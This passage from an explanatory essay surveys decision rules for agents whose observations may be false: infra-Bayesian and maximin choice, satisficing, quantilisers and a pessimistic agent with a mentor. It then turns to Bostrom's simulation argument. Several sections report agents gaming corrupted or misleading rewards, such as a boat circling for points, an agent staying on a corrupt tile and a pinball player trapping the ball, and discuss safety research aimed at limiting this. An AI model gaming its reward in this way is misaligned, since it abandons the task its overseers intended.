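In a further test, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, unlike "safe" ones, each pull of the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm that is, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected value.

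| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 0.015 |

In risky worlds, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one when its prior was accurate, but far worse when its prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's median regret. It learned which arm had the higher reward but then avoided it, because that arm would have been the trap in a risky world. Its regret of 39.6 equals the regret from 99 pulls of the worse arm, at 0.4 each.

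These results are easier to interpret than those of the first test because they show how much reward an agent gives up for protection against the worst case. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are and how wrong the prior might be, which an agent with Knightian uncertainty can't tell. Worst-case choice also protects only against dangers included in the agent's hypotheses. Every agent's hypotheses included the trap, so the test doesn't cover faults that nobody thought of. The agents also saw accurate rewards, so none had to deal with a false observation.

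Aryal and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. It covers only problems with finitely many outcomes, no changing state and few hypotheses, and they leave planning over several steps to future work. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Missing predictions as ignorance

Sets of probabilities also appear in the theory of AIXI, the idealised agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. Each environment AIXI considers is a program. Some programs stop producing predictions but keep running forever, and no algorithm can filter them all out beforehand. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.5 to "safe" and 0.3 to "dangerous", leaving 0.2 unassigned.

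Earlier work read the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent's interaction with the world ends, in effect that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose reading it as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, containing every one that gives each event at least as much probability as AIXI does. In the example, the probability of "safe" is between 0.5 and 0.7.

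They evaluate a policy over this set with the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1. For sets of this kind, the integral equals the lowest expected utility, so the agent follows maximin. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the result is the same as under the death reading, because the worst that could follow the silence is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

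The readings come apart when 0 isn't a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, and choosing 2 carries a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting from a weight of 1/2. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. The value of always choosing 2 depends on what the agent makes of the missing probability:

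- If it means death, the rewards stop, and the policy is worth 2/3. The agent prefers to choose 1.
- If it means ignorance, the worst continuation the agent can conceive of is a reward of 1 at every later step, and the policy is worth 4/3. The agent prefers to choose 2.
- If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, the danger disappears from its calculation, and the policy is worth 2.

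A worst-case rule can be the bolder one if the agent's idea of the worst case is too mild. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They show that treating missing probability as ignorance has a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate the resulting values from below. But they don't claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and they suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

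## Satisficing and other bounded rules

An agent that follows expected utility or maximin has to score every action and take the one that scores highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found artificial intelligence, pointed out that the standard rules require a payoff for every possible outcome and leave no room for unanticipated consequences. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity.

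Simon proposed a simpler procedure, which he later called *satisficing*. The agent sets an *aspiration level* that divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and stops at the first one it finds. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable. If offers come one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, the seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000.

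An agent's aspiration level can change. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research since Simon, describes agents that lower it after several options have failed. An agent may also set a separate level for each attribute, such as the price and floor area of a house, so that it never has to weigh one against the other.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of a search. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to clearly won positions instead of evaluating every line of play. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. The effort may not depend on the number of options. If 1% of them are satisfactory and the agent inspects them at random, it needs about 100 inspections on average, whether there are a hundred thousand options or a billion. Ortega, Braun and colleagues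 (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated a related search over a million options and found that extra effort brought smaller and smaller gains. They add that a random order protects the agent from an adversary who has arranged the options to exploit a fixed order.

At the valve, a robot with an aspiration level of 1 calls a person, because calling always yields 2 and opening might lose 100. If its aspiration level is 4, neither action qualifies. Simon's procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory action exists, so the robot has to look for other actions or lower its aspiration level until calling qualifies.

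### Whether satisficing is optimisation with search costs

An economist can object that the house seller is optimising after all, once one counts the cost of waiting. Suppose each further offer costs the seller $1,250 in time and upkeep, and offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. With an offer of x in hand, the average improvement from seeing one more is

(20,000 − x)² / 20,000

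This equals $1,250 when x is $15,000. The best policy is therefore to accept the first offer of $15,000 or more, as Simon's seller does. On this view the aspiration level is the solution to an optimisation problem, and satisficing adds nothing new.

The objection works for a seller who knows the range of offers and the cost of waiting. A seller who knows neither can't do the calculation, and finding out would take another search, which has its own costs. Simon notes in a footnote that his procedure avoids having to estimate the cost of more information. The same seller can still hold out for $15,000, perhaps because that would pay off a mortgage.

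Artinger and colleagues argue that whether satisficing does better than optimising depends on the type of problem. Where the agent knows the probabilities, they agree that satisficing typically does worse. They separate two other conditions that economists often merge. Under *ambiguity*, the agent can list every state and outcome but doesn't know the probabilities, as with Ellsberg's urn or a gauge that is either working or stuck, with s unknown. Under what they call *uncertainty*, the list is incomplete, as when a gauge has a fault that nobody has listed. There is then no optimum to compute, and a simple rule can outperform a complex one. Simon's argument is strongest in this case, but his procedure requires all the possible outcomes of an action to be satisfactory, which an agent with an incomplete list cannot check.

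A bolder claim is that settling for less than the best can be rational even when the agent loses nothing by finding the best. *We Are Optimizers* calls this "genuine" satisficing, as opposed to "instrumental" satisficing, and tests it on a seller called Moe. He has five offers, each 20% above the one before, so if the lowest is $15,000, the highest is about $31,100. All five stay open, he loses nothing by waiting, and he cares only about the price. It is hard to see why he should take $15,000 just because it is good enough. The case for satisficing therefore seems to rest on what the agent doesn't know or can't compute. An agent with doubtful sensors has such limits, so the case can still apply to it.

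### Robust satisficing

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a version of satisficing for agents with a best estimate that might be badly wrong. It forms part of what he calls info-gap decision theory. The agent fixes a required payoff and asks how large an error in the estimate each action can tolerate before its expected utility falls below the requirement:

robustness of an action = the largest h such that its expected utility meets the requirement for every s within h of the estimate

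The agent chooses the action with the greatest robustness. Suppose the engineers' best estimate of s is 0.05 and the gauge has read "safe".

| Required expected utility | Opening meets it up to | Calling meets it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 0.77 | always | Call |
| 2 | s = 0.66 | always | Call |
| 4 | s = 0.45 | never | Open |
| 6 | s = 0.25 | never | Open |
| 8 | s = 0.07 | never | Open |

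Opening meets a requirement of 4 as long as the estimate is off by no more than 0.40. A higher requirement leaves a smaller margin for error, and nothing meets a requirement above 8.2 even if the estimate is exactly right. The engineers don't have to state a largest possible s, as they would with maximin.

Critics, including the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, reply that this is still a worst-case rule, applied only near the estimate. If the estimate is poor, the true value may lie far from it. Suppose a third procedure met the requirement of 4 for every value of s except those between 0.30 and 0.35. Starting from the estimate of 0.05, an error of 0.25 would be enough to make this procedure fail. The robot would therefore prefer opening, which tolerates an error of 0.40, even though the third procedure works for 95% of the possible values and opening for only 45%.

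A defender can answer that small errors are more plausible than large ones if the estimate carries any information. There is a better answer for the original choice between opening and calling, because opening gets steadily worse as s rises. The values of s at which an action meets the requirement therefore always run from 0 up to some limit, and the action with the wider range also works wherever the other does. That action is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the probabilities of the different values of s. The criticism matters when the ranges don't nest in this way, as with the third procedure.

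The other common complaint is that the requirement is arbitrary. The robot switches from calling to opening as the requirement passes 2, and nothing in the problem determines whether the requirement should be 1 or 4. Sometimes it comes from outside, as when a bird needs a certain amount of food to survive the night or a factory has a legal limit on accidents. Otherwise, an engineer can look at the whole table and decide whether a higher payoff is worth a smaller margin for error. That is a legitimate use of the method, but it leaves the decision to the engineer, and an autonomous robot would still need somebody to choose the number in advance.

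### Quantilisers

Robust satisficing guards against an error in a probability. An agent's scoring of actions can also be wrong in ways that nobody has described, for instance by leaving out a harm. A maximiser is then most dangerous, because it searches for whatever action scores highest, however strange. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser* as an alternative in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

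A quantiliser starts with a *base distribution* of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f. With f = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as f shrinks towards 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

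Suppose that after a "safe" reading 5% of trained operators open the valve and 95% call. By the robot's own calculation, with s = 0.05, opening is worth 8.2 and calling is worth 2, so a maximiser would always open the valve. A quantiliser with f = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of the operators' choices, ranked by value. Half of that tenth is openings and half is calls, so the quantiliser opens the valve half the time. If 70% of the operators opened the valve, the quantiliser would always open it.

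The method limits hidden costs because a quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/f times as often as the base distribution does. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and no cost is negative, then

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/f) × expected cost of the base distribution

In the example, the operators incur any hidden cost of opening 5% of the time and the robot incurs it 50% of the time, exactly ten times as often. If people in the base distribution cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. MIRI adds that no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. This is because a strategy can respect the limit for every possible cost function only if it takes no action more than 1/f times as often as the base distribution does, and the quantiliser takes its highest-scoring actions as often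 as that allows.

One objection to satisficers is that they may build a maximiser, since a maximiser would certainly deliver a satisfactory result. A quantiliser is less likely to do this, because people rarely delegate their decisions to a newly built maximiser, and a quantiliser can do so at most 1/f times as often as people do.

The bound holds for a single decision. If the robot makes ten decisions in a row with f = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. This matters little if each action causes harm separately, but it matters more if a rare combination of actions is dangerous. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

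### Quantilisers under corrupt reward

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to the corrupt reward process, where an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may stay in a corrupt state forever. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. The house robot would find many ways of getting a high reward and choose among them at random, so the shower would be only one of many possibilities.

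Suppose there are N states, at most q of them corrupt, and that high rewards are plentiful, so that at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold. In the worst case, all q corrupt states pass it and have a true reward of 0, while the honest ones have a true reward of only δ. The agent's average true reward per step is then at least

δ × [1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)]

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer states to choose from, which lowers the second. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), and it gives

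average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Under the same assumptions, the Bayesian agent and the agent that maximises observed reward could both have a regret close to 1. The bound rises quickly with corruption, to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.75 when 25% are.

Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random would achieve nothing if corruption struck states at random instead of tending to hit the ones the agent prefers. Other kinds of randomness also don't give the same protection as a quantiliser. In one of their examples, a single action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, and many actions lead to one corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that occasionally takes a random action almost always ends up in the corrupt state. The quantiliser picks at random between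 the two states rather than among the actions, so it chooses the uncorrupted one half the time.

The bound also assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version for agents that have to keep moving, which chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. They call it impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy. For the boat race, they only guess that a quantiliser might give up about 20% of its score and gain a wide choice of winning runs, since circling in the lagoon scored about 20% more than a winning run.

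They also tried quantilisers on the grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. The grid has 25 tiles, and those that are neither corrupt nor good give a reward of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a good one. Softmax is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random, with a higher probability for those with higher estimated values. They ran each agent 100 times, and the table gives the average true reward.

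| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With two or four good tiles, the quantilisers scored roughly what a random choice among the good and corrupt tiles would give (0.60 and 0.72, respectively). With one good tile, a random choice would give 0.45, but the two stricter quantilisers scored far below that. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything for this grid because it assumes that high rewards are plentiful, and most tiles here give a reward of only 0.1. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. The standard deviations for two and four good tiles were between 0.32 and 0.45,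 so an operator with one robot could do much worse than the average.

### When the high scorers or the base distribution can't be trusted

A quantiliser does badly if corrupt states are common among those that score well. If ten states pass the threshold and eight of them are corrupt, an agent that picks among them at random picks a corrupt one 80% of the time. In a staged world every high score may be false, and choosing at random then gives no protection.

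An unsafe base distribution causes a different problem. If 5% of operators skip a safety check to save time, and skipping it scores well, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 may skip it half the time. Even good operators may be an unsafe guide for an agent with doubtful senses. They open the valve after a "safe" reading because their gauges usually work, and a robot that imitates them copies this habit even when its own gauge is stuck. The cost bound still holds, but only relative to an operator fooled by the same gauge.

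Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on any benefit the score leaves out. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These average to 0, so the distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantiliser with f = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions and does 100 units of harm each time. Without an upper limit on hidden benefits, the quantiliser has no guarantee, whereas imitating the base distribution still has one.

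Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilisers learned from 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings of human play, respectively.

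Quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks, because each maximiser earned a high reward but did the real task badly. Only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping task, with f = 0.01, did substantially better than copying the recordings. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, so theory and results didn't match well. In a post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey writes that the method is most useful when some fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise an agent may do best to imitate.

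### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A quantiliser takes its caution from what people usually do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a trusted person with a worst-case rule. Their agent starts with prior probabilities over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it works as follows:

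1. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until together they exceed a fixed share β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. This is maximin, with a set that changes as the evidence comes in.
3. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world.
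4. If that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Step 4 is necessary because a pessimist avoids anything unfamiliar and would never discover that some of it is safe unless the mentor explored for it.

A simplified valve robot has two models, "working" and "stuck", with s = 0.05. After a "safe" reading, "working" has a probability of 0.943. If β is 0.9, that model is enough on its own, and the robot opens the valve because opening is worth 8.7 under it. If β is 0.95, the robot must also include "stuck", under which opening is worth −1, so its own policy is to call. The designer's choice of β therefore determines whether the robot opens or calls, much as the endpoint of a range determined the choice under maximin. The agent also needs a prior to rank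 its models, and an agent with Knightian uncertainty may have no grounds for one.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0. They also prove that, for any event simple enough to belong to a chosen class, designers can set up the models and β so that, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to describe the event, which partly answers Lehman and colleagues' complaint about unlisted dangers.

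The guarantee requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy to be among its models of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter can use a class that contains every environment a program can approximate, so the first condition excludes very little in theory, but nobody can run the resulting agent. They hope that practical approximations will keep its good behaviour, but have not shown this. They also cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

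Two further limits matter for an agent whose senses may be false. The theorem is about histories of actions, observations and rewards, so it doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in them. If the gauge is on the wrong valve, the robot might release steam next door without any sign of it in its record. The agent also maximises *observed* reward. A house robot of this kind could avoid the shower as long as nobody had ever stood there, but once the mentor had done so, the lack of precedent would no longer stop it.

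Experiments on these rules are scarce, and nobody appears to have tested quantilisers, robust satisficing or the pessimistic agent on the AI systems of 2025 or 2026. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from a related trade-off, in which an agent can stay safe by never acting on its predictions, or maximise expected utility and accept a significant chance of a bad outcome. The paper studies how to base actions on uncertain predictions, but it does not test any of these rules. The evidence for them is therefore mainly theorems, and the choice between them depends on which inputs a designer can supply.

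### The rules at the valve

The table applies each rule to the valve robot after a single "safe" reading, with the original payoffs.

| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One value for s | The highest average payoff, if that value is right | Opens if s is below 0.66 |
| Maximin expected utility | A set of values for s | The best worst case within the set | Calls if the set includes a value above 0.66 |
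| Simon's satisficing | An aspiration level and a full list of each action's outcomes | A satisfactory outcome, if some action qualifies | Calls at a level of 2 or below; finds no suitable action above 2 |
| Robust satisficing | A best estimate of s and a required payoff | The required expected payoff over the widest range of error around the estimate | With an estimate of 0.05, calls for a requirement of 1 and opens for a requirement of 4 |
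| Quantiliser with f = 0.1 | A way to score actions and a trusted base distribution | An expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution | With s = 0.05, opens half the time if 5% of operators open, and always if at least 10% do |
| Pessimistic agent | A prior over models that include the truth, a value for β, and a mentor | In the long run, at least the mentor's performance; with high probability, no unprecedented event of the chosen class caused by the agent | With s = 0.05, opens if β is 0.9; calls if β is 0.95, unless it defers to the mentor |

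## Estimating the chance of being simulated by counting observers

An agent can't use past records to estimate the chance that its surroundings are staged, because no such records exist for whole worlds. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed counting observers instead. He argued that if most minds with experiences like yours are in simulations, you are probably in one too.

The argument concerns *ancestor simulations*, in which a technologically mature or "posthuman" civilisation simulates its own history, including the minds of the people in it. Bostrom, in *The Simulation Argument*, an annotated list of the debate, states the conclusion as a choice. At least one of these claims is true:

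1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom does not assert the third. He thinks we currently lack grounds for ruling out any of them.

The argument assumes that a program with the right structure, run on a computer, would have experiences as a brain does. Anyone who thinks that only brains have experiences can reject the argument for that reason. An artificial agent can't reject it on the same grounds, because it already runs on a computer and needs to know only whether the world it acts on is simulated.

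Ancestor simulations also take a lot of computing power. Bostrom estimated that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post announcing a published response to Vazza, objects that this does not address Bostrom's basic premise. That seems right, because an ancestor simulation has to reproduce people's experiences, not every particle, and Bostrom expects simulators to take large computational shortcuts.

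### The formula

Let f be the share of civilisations that reach the required stage and run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of them runs. If every history, real or simulated, contains H people, then for each civilisation there are H real people and on average fNH simulated ones. H cancels:

simulated fraction = fNH / (fNH + H) = fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in 100,000 runs simulations, but each of those runs a million. Then f = 0.00001, N = 1,000,000 and fN = 10, so the simulated fraction is 10/11, or about 91%. If each ran only a thousand, fN would be 0.01 and the fraction about 1%.

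Because N could be enormous, f has to be tiny to keep the fraction of people like us who are simulated low. This is a problem for Harris's argument in *The simulation argument reconsidered* that civilisations have reason to avoid running simulations because doing so might get their own world shut down. Bostrom answers that almost all civilisations would have to act on that reason, because a few exceptions would be enough for most people like us to be simulated.

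H cancels only if the histories that civilisations simulate are about as populous as the others. Suppose the civilisations that run simulations have short histories of a billion people each, while the rest have a trillion each. With fN = 10, there are then only 10 billion simulated people for every trillion real ones, and the fraction falls to about 1%. In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki pointed out that the original argument overlooked this, and proposed two patches, each of which preserves the conclusion. One is to assume that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor.

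### From a fraction to a probability

The formula describes a population. To get from there to a claim about yourself you need a further principle, which Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), writes in roughly this form:

P(I am simulated | a fraction x of human-like observers are simulated) = x

The *indifference principle* assigns equal probability to situations you cannot tell apart. If, for all you know, you could be any of 11 people, and 10 of them are simulated, the principle gives a probability of 10/11 that you are simulated. Such beliefs are *self-locating*, because they concern which observer you are, or where or when you are. You could know exactly how many people are simulated and still not know whether you are one of them.

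The principle gives a probability only once x is known, so if x is uncertain, you have to average over its possible values. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) reads Bostrom as giving roughly a 1/3 probability to the claim that simulated people greatly outnumber real ones. If there are hardly any simulations when that claim is false, the chance of being simulated is also about 1/3. The astronomer David Kipping has done a fuller Bayesian calculation of this kind. The 91% in the example depends on values of f and N that nobody has measured.

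### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The best-known defence of indifference is Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base, and Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. Dup is reading the same message, and the Force will torture him unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

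Dr. Evil and Dup both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, though Dup's memories of this are misleading. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give a probability of 1/2 to being Dr. Evil and 1/2 to being Dup, and that he ought to surrender.

Elga's principle is that similar *centred worlds* deserve equal probability. A centred world is a possible world (a complete way the world might be) together with a marked person and time. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and their marked people are in subjectively indistinguishable states.

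In his argument for it, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss doesn't affect the duplication. Let a be the probability that Al, on waking, should give to being the original.

1. In a variant of the case, only one of the two wakes up. Heads wakes Al and tails wakes the duplicate.
2. Whoever wakes can conclude "either heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate".
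3. Elga holds that this person should still give heads a probability of 10%. Somebody was going to wake up in exactly this state however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin.
4. The same must then hold in the original case if Al learns the statement in step 2, so

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1

The only solution is a = 1/2. If Al trusted his memories completely, whoever woke in the variant would be sure the coin had landed heads, even though it lands tails nine times in ten. Elga thinks this is plainly wrong.

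Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the argument is circular because its analysis of the variant uses a claim that only someone who already accepts indifference can justify. This is a serious worry because, if Al's memories made him 80% confident of being the original, the left side of the equation would be 0.31 and he would reject step 3. Elga doesn't argue this way, but a defender could support step 3 without mentioning indifference, on the grounds that over many repetitions the person who wakes would be most accurate about the coin by staying at 10%. But this measure of accuracy counts the duplicate's errors equally with Al's, which an opponent could refuse to do.

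*Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether there is a correct answer. It separates *pure* self-locating uncertainty, as in Al's case, from a superficial kind. A robot that switches on once, at an unknown hour, has the superficial kind, because its doubt about the time is doubt about which of two histories took place, and evidence and known chances can settle that. In the pure case, the whole history is known, and the paper holds that rationality does not determine how the agent must divide its confidence. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, makes the related objection that relying on indifference confuses risk with uncertainty. I think the best defence of Elga's rule in the pure case is that any uneven split needs a reason, and the set-up removes all the usual ones.

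Even if Elga is right, his principle is narrower than the one Bostrom needs. It applies only within a single possible world. Elga calls it absurd to give a brain in a vat in some other possible world the same probability as your actual situation merely because you couldn't tell the difference. He thinks you may reasonably give very little weight to an ordinary sceptical hypothesis of that kind, but not to the hypothesis that you are a duplicate when you are already confident that duplicates of you exist. The principle also covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable, whereas most of Bostrom's simulated people would have different lives from yours.

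Elga is somewhat uneasy about his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and face torture if they *do* surrender. With 998 of these, one Dup and himself, his chance of being Dup would be one in a thousand. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. It seems odd for the fate of the Earth to depend on who makes more brains, but this oddness doesn't show which premise is false.

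### Which observers to count

The fraction of observers who are simulated depends on the group being counted, called the *reference class*. Suppose there is one real history with 100 billion people, 10 billion of them in the twenty-first century, and ten simulations that each cover only that century and contain 10 billion people. Half of all the people are simulated. Among those who seem to live in the twenty-first century, the fraction is 10/11.

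For a reader who seems to live in the twenty-first century, the second figure is clearly better because it uses more of the reader's evidence. But adding further details, such as a name and an address, may shrink the class to one person, leaving nothing to count. Thomas allows any class, provided the details it leaves out make no real difference to whether one is simulated. He uses the class of people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.

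If simulators prefer interesting lives, a dull life is some evidence of being real. Bostrom considers such arguments weak and speculative. Thomas adds that a simulation of a whole world would contain dull people too, even if its makers ran it for a few famous ones.

The count could also include *Boltzmann brains*, conscious brain-states that form briefly by chance from random thermal fluctuations. Some cosmological models imply that these vastly outnumber ordinary and simulated people. The philosopher Lyle Crawford concluded that something must be wrong with reasoning by counting observers. Bostrom prefers to fault the models, and notes that cosmologists mostly treat the problem as a reason to reject theories in which such brains dominate.

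Counting also becomes ambiguous if there are infinitely many real people and infinitely many simulated ones, because the simulated fraction then depends on the order in which they are listed. If the list repeats ten simulated people followed by one real person, the fraction approaches 10/11, but the same people can all be listed in a repeating pattern of one simulated and ten real, and then it approaches 1/11. Counting within ever larger regions of space may not settle the matter, since the answer may depend on how the regions grow. Thomas assumes a finite reference class and acknowledges that reasoning from frequencies faces general and serious problems without one. The same difficulty arises for ordinary instruments, since an infinite universe would also contain infinitely many gauges, and the operator would still be sensible to use the service records.

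### Weatherson's "sumans"

Weatherson grants for the sake of argument that most minds like ours are simulated. He disputes the inference from this to one's own case, using the example of a rational agent called Rat. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while listening to Go-Betweens bootlegs, watching baseball, drinking beer, rocking in her chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Almost nobody else, simulated or not, has had this experience (C).

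Weatherson defines a *suman* as either a human who has had C or a simulated person who has not. Since C is rare, nearly all simulated people are sumans and nearly all humans are not. If more than 90% of human-like agents are simulated, then more than 85% are sumans.

Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. If she applies the indifference principle to both questions, she gives a probability above 0.9 to being simulated and above 0.85 to being a suman. The probability that she is both must then be at least 0.75. But anyone who is both has not had C, so Rat would have to be at least 75% confident that she never had an experience she knows she had.

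Weatherson argues that the form of the definitions can't justify banning "suman" as an artificial category. One can equally well define a human as a suman who has had C or a non-suman who has not, which makes "human" look like the artificial category.

A better repair is to apply the principle before Rat knows anything about herself and then update on C. Suppose C is equally likely for simulated and real people. Her probability of being simulated then stays at 0.9, while her probability of being a suman drops to 0.1, because a suman with C is human. The contradiction is gone. Weatherson finds this version of the principle reasonable but doubts the premise that Rat's evidence is independent of whether she is simulated. He gives three reasons:

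- Her evidence may include more than her experiences. If it includes the fact that light is striking her eyes, she can't be simulated, since simulated people have no eyes.
- Two pieces of evidence can each be irrelevant to a hypothesis while the two together are relevant.
- Having no reason to think C more likely for humans is different from having a reason to think it equally likely for both.

On the first point, defenders of the argument reply that in a detailed simulation the word "eyes" refers to whatever the inhabitants see with, so simulated people do have eyes in their own sense of the word. Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues more generally that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation. This reasoning works well for eyes and chairs but less well for distant galaxies, which a simulator might show only as images in the sky.

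In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replies to Weatherson on both the question of evidence and the artificial predicates. He argues that Weatherson has misread the principle and has no sound argument against the right reading. The "suman" trick does go too far if taken as an attack on all counting. The operator can apply the overall rate of sticking to a gauge with its own pattern of scratches, having seen many gauges and learned that scratches make no difference. But nobody has compared a sample of simulated lives with a sample of real ones, so Weatherson's third reason still has force. He concludes only that Rat breaks no rule of reasoning if she is confident she is human, even while knowing that most minds like hers are simulated.

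### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas tries to solve a different problem with the argument, which is that it is hard to get evidence that simulated people outnumber real ones. If you are simulated, the computers you can see are evidence about your own world, not about the world running it. He therefore asks what ratio of simulated to real people you should expect *on the supposition that you are real*, because your ordinary evidence would then be about the unsimulated world. He also points out that the argument needs only a high expected ratio, which is possible even if the ratio is unlikely to be high.

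In his example, if you are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The possibilities then have these relative weights:

| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| No simulations, and you are real | 9 |
| Simulations, and you are real | 1 |
| Simulations, and you are simulated | 100 |

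The first two weights come from the supposition, and by the indifference principle the third is 100 times the second, so the odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10. Thomas proves that in general these odds are at least as high as the expected ratio, so even a small chance of a huge number of simulations can make it likely that you are in one.

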